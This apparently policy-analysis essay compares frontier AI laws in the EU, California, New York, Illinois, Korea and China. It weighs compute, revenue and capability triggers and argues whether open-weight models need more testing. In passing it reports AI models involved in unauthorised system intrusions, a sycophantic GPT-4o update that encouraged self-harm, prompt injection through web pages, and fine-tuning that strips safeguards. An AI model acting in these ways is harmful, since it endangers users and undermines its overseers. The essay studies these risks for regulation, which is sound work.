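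Only large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased model weights. A large developer's transparency reports must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

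SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047 even for large developers. Each must describe how it "approaches" testing and then keep to that description, but the law doesn't set any particular test or require red-teaming or exploratory research. A company can commit to both in its framework, but it can also promise much less and still comply. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, a delay meant to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, but the enacted law doesn't require audits.

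The revenue line also determines who can be fined. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a serious incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it, although an employee it punished for speaking up could still sue.

In its findings, the legislature says the law should track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold already achieves that, because a firm whose models are well behind the frontier will usually fall below it. The revenue test lightens the duties of firms that are at the frontier but have low sales. The instructions for the yearly review explain this test better, since they say the "large" category should cover "well-resourced" developers. The compute test is therefore meant to match duties to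 risk, while the revenue test matches them to capacity. The legislature also concedes that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

Open-weight developers get no exemption. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so posting the weights counts. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore point to a published textbook but not to a rival's downloadable model that gives the same answers.

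Some of the incident rules fit open releases poorly. Developers must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but if the licence lets anyone modify the model, such a modification may count as authorised and fall outside this rule. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that its model helped to cause, if it learned of the model's role.

SB 53 has no exemption for universities and no category for start-ups apart from its revenue threshold. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cluster meant to widen access to computing power, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

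### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. Its original thresholds were more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced its thresholds and much of its text with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

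Under the amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, every frontier developer must provide the same short transparency report as in California. It must also report incidents within 72 hours and, as in California, may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have a framework, slightly more demanding than California's, that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the scheme. The fines, which apply only to large developers, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState notes that the final act has neither the audits nor the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

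New York is the only one of the three states that expressly exempts universities. The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Open-weight developers have no exemption. The new regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, may consider adding reporting requirements, and the act does not limit that power to large developers. A small laboratory's duties could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature.

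Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law again uses California's thresholds. Every frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents within 72 hours, and must not make false statements or punish safety staff who raise an alarm. The framework duty for large developers begins in 2028.

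The main novelty in the Illinois law is an annual independent audit for large developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. Neither of the other two states requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report with any necessary redactions.

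Unlike the external evaluation described earlier, this audit checks whether the company complied with its framework and reporting duties, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model or search it for new behaviour. If a company's framework promised only a few weak tests, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had run them all. A small developer exempt from the audit therefore avoids a check on promises it was never required to make.

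California and New York count someone as a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model with a thousandth of that amount is outside both laws. The Illinois definition is less explicit. Since the count of operations includes the original training run, someone could argue that the start-up has trained a frontier model, but the narrower reading, which excludes the start-up, seems more likely. Illinois also has no university exemption, but its definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which may leave out state universities.

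All three states add the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, to the developer's own. If the company of 5,000 bought 60% of the laboratory and controlled it, all the company's revenue would count, including sales that have nothing to do with AI. A 30% stake without control would add none, so an American laboratory can take large minority investments from rich companies and stay below the revenue threshold. In the EU, a 30% stake would add 30% of the company's staff and finances.

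Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets these laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, even if the developer is based elsewhere. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As training gets cheaper, more of those models are likely to come from companies with modest sales, and the revenue threshold will then spare more developers than it does today.

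### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace these thresholds or add another set. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also have required twice-yearly audits at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

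The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version that would let states keep stronger protections. Illinois could then keep requiring its audits even if the federal law required less.

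Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a framework the company published in June. That framework would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

The spending test would close a gap in the state laws. A laboratory with $30 million in sales and a $1.2 billion research budget counts as small under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Anthropic's framework would cover it. Research spending is also a better measure than sales of whether a firm can afford testers. However, the framework counts only revenue from AI, so it could miss a supermarket chain with billions in sales that trained one frontier model on a research budget too small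 to meet the spending test. The state laws would treat that chain as large.

Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review the companies and their models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A small frontier developer could then lose even its light state duties without gaining federal ones, depending on how much of the state laws survived. Anthropic's revenue is well above the line, so the company is not asking for an exemption for itself.

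The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of his examples, which included age-verification laws and differing definitions of AI products. But it is a weak argument against the three frontier laws, because they use the same two thresholds and impose no duties on a firm that trains only models below 10^26 operations. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, opposed a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

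Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and they have largely resisted weakening state safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster than Congress. The states' $500 million threshold is therefore likely to matter for some time. The federal proposals, as reported, depend on compute and money and have no separate rule for open-weight models.

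### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria for how advanced and how risky they are. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents. The duties depend on the system, not the developer's revenue, so in this respect South Korea is closer to the EU than to California.

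The Korean rules use size to decide which foreign firms must appoint a local representative. A firm without an office in the country must do so if it has at least 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. Ten billion won is about $7 million, far below the American revenue threshold, but appointing a contact person for the regulator is a much smaller burden than a full set of safety duties.

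China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to those who offer a service to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop models without offering such a service are not covered, however large they are. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not exempt small firms. They also have no separate rule for someone who only publishes weights, although a company that downloads those weights and builds a public chatbot clearly provides a service.

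### One laboratory under four laws

Suppose the laboratory of 40 people had $30 million in revenue last year and has no parent company. It trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations and posts the weights under a free licence, for users in the EU and all three states. The table lists its duties from January 2028, when the state laws will be fully in force.

| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
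|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for severe dangers | Yes, including red-teaming | No | No | No |
| Do open-ended testing | Yes, if it signs the Code | No | No | No |
| Bring in outside evaluators or auditors | Yes, if it signs the Code, with exceptions | No | No | No |
| Adopt a framework for managing severe risks | Yes, if it signs the Code | No | No | No |
| Give information about the model | Technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Short transparency report | Short transparency report | Short transparency report |
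| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Protect staff who report dangers | Yes, under EU whistleblower law | Yes | Not in the RAISE Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking these duties | €15 million | None in SB 53 at this size | None in the RAISE Act at this size | None in SB 315 at this size |

In the EU, the model is ten times over the threshold for systemic risk, so the laboratory must document and test it despite the free licence. Because the laboratory is small, signing the Code would let it write shorter reports and use simpler governance, but would not exempt it from testing.

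In the three states, the laboratory could meet its release duties with a single web page. Offering the model through an API instead would not change which state duties apply. If its revenue passed $500 million during 2027, however, it would become a large developer in all three states on 1 January 2028. It would then owe each state a framework and summaries of its risk assessments, even if it still offered the same model, and the Illinois audit requirement would apply from the end of March.

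## Is a smaller firm's model less dangerous?

Legislators can defend the revenue threshold in the three American states on the grounds that small firms have less capacity to comply. They can also defend it on grounds of risk, but only if small firms build less dangerous models or use them less dangerously.

### Why size might track risk

The most obvious link between a firm's size and its model's danger is the cost of training. At the price implied by California's vetoed bill, $1 per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, which few small firms can afford. Caputo (2025) explains that this link appealed to regulators because, if capability comes from ever larger training runs, they can find the most capable developers by tracking computing resources, and the duties fall on the big companies best able to bear them.

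A large company's model also tends to have more users, so a single flaw can do more damage. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies depend on. An attacker who planted hidden instructions in web pages the system reads could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon.

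Large companies also run more copies of their own models internally as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The unauthorised intrusions into computer systems that came to light in 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all large developers.

Those incidents are weaker evidence about small firms' models than they appear. Suppose two equally dangerous models each break into a system once in every 500,000 agent runs. A company that starts 5 million runs a year should expect ten intrusions a year. A laboratory that starts 10,000 should expect one every 50 years, so its clean record would be almost no evidence that its model was safer. The laboratory might also have nobody watching closely enough to notice an intrusion.

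The incidents are better evidence for regulating how much a company uses its own agents. California's requirement for summaries of internal risks does something like this, but whether it applies depends on a company's revenue. A laboratory with few customers and plenty of chips could run as many agents as a company with much higher revenue.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for basing duties on the developer. Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and leave open how heavy the duties should be.

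Their main reason is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model secure. A company might also own a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own tests, yet someone using them together might do serious harm.

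Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. The bank comparison suits a model behind an API, which the company keeps changing and has to keep defending. It suits the laboratory's downloadable model less well, because the laboratory cannot protect copies that other people hold, however well it is managed.

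A company-based rule also spares legislators from having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to software tools, and a model-based law must specify which of these changes require a new report. A company-based rule could instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability they had found, whatever they called the model. Legislators would also find it easier to keep up with companies' spending than with changes in how models are trained.

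A company could divide its research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat connected firms as one. The affiliate rules in the three state laws are an example. They take more seriously the objection that models well behind the frontier could become dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. They concede that company-based regulation might then be inadequate, and that they have no "very good answer" for those models.

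That concession limits how far the argument helps small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan give good reasons for extra duties on the biggest developers, but they do not claim that everyone else's models are safe. Limited capacity among both start-ups and regulators is a reason for a high spending limit, which would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate their few experts where they see the greatest need.

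A more recent proposal in Lawfare would have a self-regulatory organisation write the rules. This is an industry body, supervised by government, whose rules legally bind its members. All frontier developers would have to join, so the scheme would still need a definition of a frontier developer, which involves the same choice of trigger.

### Low revenue and strong models

Some developers with low sales already make widely used models. The Chinese companies Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so their finances are public. The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say about the 2 Chinese AI start-ups* (2026) gives their revenue for 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives their losses. The figures for Anthropic are its own projections from December 2025, collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

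| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Loss in 2025 | Above the $500 million line in US state laws? | Within the EU's turnover limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $79 million | $250 million | No | Small mid-cap only |
| Z.ai | $104.8 million | $680 million | No | Small mid-cap only |
| Anthropic | About $4.5 billion | About $5.2 billion | Yes | No |

In July, Fortune (2026) described Chinese models as competitive with American ones on capability, though the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. At one point that month, Chinese companies made six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models. The six included models from MiniMax and Z.ai, which shows that a company with $79 million in sales can have one of the most popular models on a major marketplace. They also included models from Tencent and Xiaomi, which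 are huge, so the ranking does not show that small firms in general have caught up.

The revenue gap is much wider. Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A regulator that ranked developers by sales would place these firms much further behind the frontier than their models are.

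Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax would count as an SME in the EU. Both exceed the €50 million turnover limit and, given the size of the losses they can absorb, almost certainly exceed the €43 million balance sheet limit. But both are below the €150 million turnover limit for a small mid-cap, so either would qualify if it had fewer than 750 staff, including its share of any connected firms' staff. It could then use the lighter reporting and governance rules in the European Code. If revenue grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025, both would pass €150 million that year but still have less than half the revenue that makes a developer "large" in California.

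Ownership could matter more for Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Fortune reported that its backers include the technology group Alibaba and the investment firm HongShan, and that a funding round in January 2026 valued it at $10 billion. The EU test does not count valuation. The leniency towards venture capital might cover HongShan, but Alibaba could count as a partner. If Alibaba held 25%, 3,000 employees would be enough to put Moonshot over the small mid-cap limit, and Alibaba has many times that number. If it held just under 25% and had no control over Moonshot, none of its employees would count.

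These companies have low sales but spend heavily. Adding each company's loss to its revenue puts yearly costs at roughly $330 million for MiniMax and $785 million for Z.ai. Both would fall below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger even if they had spent all of that on research. Their accounts therefore show that revenue is a poor guide to capability, but they don't show that a firm without much money can build a strong model.

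Firms that follow the leaders might need less money because they can copy what works. If so, they should run fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and considered the evidence inconclusive because it had data on only three companies.

### How quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated

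Even if a strong model takes a lot of money today, an equally strong one will take less later. Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ r^t.

Estimates of r vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between about 3 and 4, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5.

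Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their averages were Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which makes the factor about 6. But they could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results for those families ranged from 1 to 50.

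Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10× per year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The highest of these estimates is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. That measure is more relevant to a small firm, which needs to match an existing model, not advance the frontier.

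Suppose training a model now takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need later.

| Time | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

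A developer could match the model while staying below the state threshold almost immediately. It could also stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after just over two years at the low rate, or within seven months at the high rate. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the training run would cost $3.7 million after three years at the low rate and about $460 at the high rate.

The second price is hard to believe. Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, according to Epoch AI, so the savings may be smaller for smaller runs. In one experiment, replacing an older design with a modern one made training 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Trends fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results, such as a rate of 30,000 a year. But even at the low rate, many start-ups that knew the methods could afford the training in three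 years.

A developer can reduce training compute further through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original's capability with 3% of its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep comparably capable models below legal thresholds.

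Legislators could lower the threshold. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they must do so if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. But a lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, because developers using older methods would still get weak models from the same compute. Barnett adds that compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without new legislation, whereas California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out.

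Ball and Ramakrishnan worry, conversely, that as leading developers use more compute, a fixed threshold will eventually cover models far behind the frontier and leave regulators with too many to oversee properly. Whether the threshold should cover those models depends on the danger it is meant to address. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear, so a threshold meant to catch that ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the concern is unfamiliar behaviour in the newest models, the threshold should rise with the frontier, so a single threshold cannot address both dangers.

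Training compute also leaves out inference, the computing a model does when it answers a request. Many recent models give better answers when they have longer to work on a problem. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet California's vetoed bill would almost certainly not have covered it, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds attaches a duty to inference.

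### Firms that modify someone else's model

A small firm can get a strong model by modifying an existing one instead of training its own. Fortune reported that when the coding start-up Cursor launched its Composer 2 service, users worked out that it had built the underlying model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor co-founder later acknowledged that the company should have said so from the start. If a company can launch a prominent product without disclosing the model underneath, a regulator may struggle to find the thousands of lesser-known modified models.

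Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine whether such firms should have duties of their own. They call anyone who modifies another developer's model a downstream developer, and the original maker an upstream developer. Modifying a model includes retraining it and making additions around it, such as software that lets it browse the web or act as an agent.

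Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques tested improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, a firm might use another 10^23 and get a model that performs, on some tasks, as if its training had taken more than 5 × 10^25. The firm's 10^23 operations would be far below the level at which the EU treats a company that modifies a model as a provider.

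Modifying a model can also weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. In one study, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A firm that adapts a model to answer customers' questions could therefore make it more dangerous without realizing it. Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

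Direct duties would let a regulator act against a firm that makes a model more dangerous, without going through the upstream developer. Well-meaning firms would also know what to check. Even a simple registration rule would help regulators learn who is modifying powerful models, and why.

The drawback is the number of firms involved. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many appeared to be modified versions of others. Rules for all of them would be hard to enforce and would burden small firms most. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to test the changes properly, especially if it can access the model only through an API.

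The alternative is to make the upstream developer responsible. It could test how its model behaves after likely modifications, vet the firms that want to make them, and leave a margin of safety for changes it did not foresee. Most of these measures depend on controlling access, so many are impractical for open models, although developers can still test those before release. Upstream developers might also respond by banning useful modifications or monitoring their customers too closely.

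Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers, then directly regulating those who modify models if serious harm continues. This rule would apply only if the original model was already regulated, and only to a firm that knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe its changes could create unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against it.

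That rule would cover the cheap removal of safeguards, which the EU's compute limit for modifiers misses. But firms would have to judge their own risk, and some will not do it carefully. The rule also wouldn't cover a firm that greatly improved an unregulated model. It doesn't depend on a modifier's size, which Williams and colleagues rate as "not a good proxy for risk".

### The errors of each trigger

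Basing duties on a model's measured capabilities would come closest to what regulators care about. But if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public relies on large developers for much of what it knows about these dangers. Capabilities can also change during training, and experts disagree about how to measure some of them.

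Cost and compute are easier to measure, but developers can dispute whether to include failed runs, versions abandoned halfway through, and the use of another model to generate training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated or discarded work would let developers hide substantial parts of a project.

| Trigger | Dangerous models it can miss | Harmless models it can catch |
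|---|---|---|
| Headcount | A strong model from a small team with rented chips | A simple transcription model from a large employer |
| Revenue | A strong model from a firm that lives on investors' money | A weak model from a company with large sales elsewhere |
| Training cost | A strong model trained after prices fall, or a cheap modification that removes safeguards | An expensive model that turned out badly |
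| Training compute | An efficient or distilled model, or one that becomes dangerous with more inference | A large model for a narrow, safe task, if the law covers such models |
| Measured capability | A model whose developer tested it poorly, or whose danger nobody has a test for | A model that passes biology exams but is no help in a real laboratory |

A regulator can avoid some of these errors by using compute first and then capability. A compute threshold can determine which developers must run a first set of tests, and *Beyond Training* supports using one as an initial screen. The results can then determine how much further testing the model needs. A developer above the threshold could not skip the first tests, although it could still do them badly. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for tests it did not need. If it misses a dangerous model, that model may not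 be tested at all, which is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first tests cheap.

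## Does publishing a model's weights call for less testing or more?

A compute threshold treats the laboratory and the company in the opening case alike, because it depends only on how each trained its model. After training, the laboratory posts its weights online while the company sells access through an API. Because of this difference, some people think the laboratory should test more than the company, and others think it should test less.

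### Why openness might call for more testing

The argument for more testing starts from the fact that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

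Finding a flaw before release matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can keep using old copies after the flaw is discovered. Suppose a flaw does the same amount of harm every month, and outsiders discover it one month after release. A company that runs the model only on its own servers corrects it then, so the flaw does one month of harm. If a laboratory publishes the weights and people keep using old copies for two years, the flaw does 24 months of harm. With equal numbers of users, a test that catches the flaw before release prevents 24 times as much harm in the laboratory's case.

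A laboratory that publishes a model's weights also can no longer watch for misuse or block users, and people can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Filters that check requests and answers are separate software, so anyone with the weights can leave them out without retraining. Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining will defeat any model's safeguards, so protection can only make removing them take more work.

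*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups, from ordinary people who run a model as they find it to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. But an ordinary user who couldn't remove a model's safeguards can download a copy from someone who has. The laboratory therefore can't assume that most users will get a version with its safeguards intact.

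Together these steps make testing before release the laboratory's last chance to act on what it finds, which is why Brundage called lighter red-teaming for open models backwards. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that a dangerous capability should trigger precautions at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one, and that testers should measure the most a well-resourced user could get out of the weights. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM open-weight models. Z.ai was recommending stricter treatment of its own products, although the framework doesn't bind anyone.

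Defenders of open models reply that closed models are less well controlled than this argument implies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that API safeguards can fail too, and that customers have sometimes used closed developers' retraining services to remove a model's refusals. These failures narrow the difference between open and closed models but don't eliminate it, because a closed developer can still suspend the service when it discovers the problem.

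A better reply is that irreversibility matters only if the model can do serious harm. Developers can't recall a speech-transcription program after releasing it, but they have no need to. The argument for more testing therefore applies to a laboratory whose model is about as capable as the company's, and mainly to the risks of misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

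### Why openness might call for less testing

Supporters of lighter duties often begin with the benefits of outside inspection. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. They argue that open models can improve safety because independent researchers can examine them and many people can build defences. They cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says most security specialists think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who would often get the tools anyway. Some safety research, such as tracing how a model reaches its answers, also requires the weights.

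But the public can inspect a model only after its release. If a researcher finds that the company's model helps with a dangerous pathogen, the company can change it that afternoon, whereas if the laboratory's model has the same fault, she can warn people and help the laboratory improve its next one. The comparison with security tools is also limited, because defenders can often fix a software flaw once they know about it, but correcting a model doesn't fix the copies that attackers keep.

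A developer can get much of the benefit of outside inspection earlier by giving trusted outsiders the weights before everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system of this kind, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and context. Outside inspection should therefore add to the developer's own testing rather than replace any of it.

Another argument is that heavy duties could end open release. A laboratory facing them might keep its model behind an API, or never train it. A hospital that wants to analyse records without sending them to another company would then lose an option, and so would developers who adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models can weaken the market power of a few large developers.

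De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that broad liability rules and duties to monitor or control a model favour closed developers, because open ones cannot see or control what users do. He gives California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example. His objection is sound for those duties, but it doesn't apply to testing before release, when the laboratory has as much control over its model as the company has over its own. The laboratory may have to pay for extra tests on modified versions. The duty is meant to stop a release if the results show the model is too dangerous to publish.

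The remaining argument for less testing is that one more open model may add very little danger if people can already get something similar.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned this argument into a method. They ask how much a release adds to the danger that already exists:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is how to judge the risks of openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method's six steps to software that searches other software for security flaws. Attackers can use such tools to break in, and defenders can use them to make repairs.

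1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who might do what, and with which resources. In this case, individual hackers, small groups or states might use an open model to find flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also had an advantage, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
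3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same tools to find flaws first, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. A closed developer could monitor such use more easily, but would struggle to tell a criminal from a security consultant.
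5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not face a dramatic shift in favour of attackers.

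Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexualised images of real people made without consent, so the method doesn't automatically favour openness. Open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, could run on an ordinary laptop, and had already caused clear harm.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. This means only that those six didn't prove that open models add risk. A regulator who concludes from this that open models add no risk is misusing the method.

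### How far behind are open models?

Two parts of the cyber analysis depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If defenders can use a closed model for some months before attackers get an equally good open one, they can find and fix flaws first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this lead in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on longer simulated attacks. The best known of these attacks has 32 steps, targets a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

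| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | Level with closed models released 4 months earlier | Level with a closed model released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Level with a closed model released almost 7 months earlier | Below a closed model released 7 months earlier |

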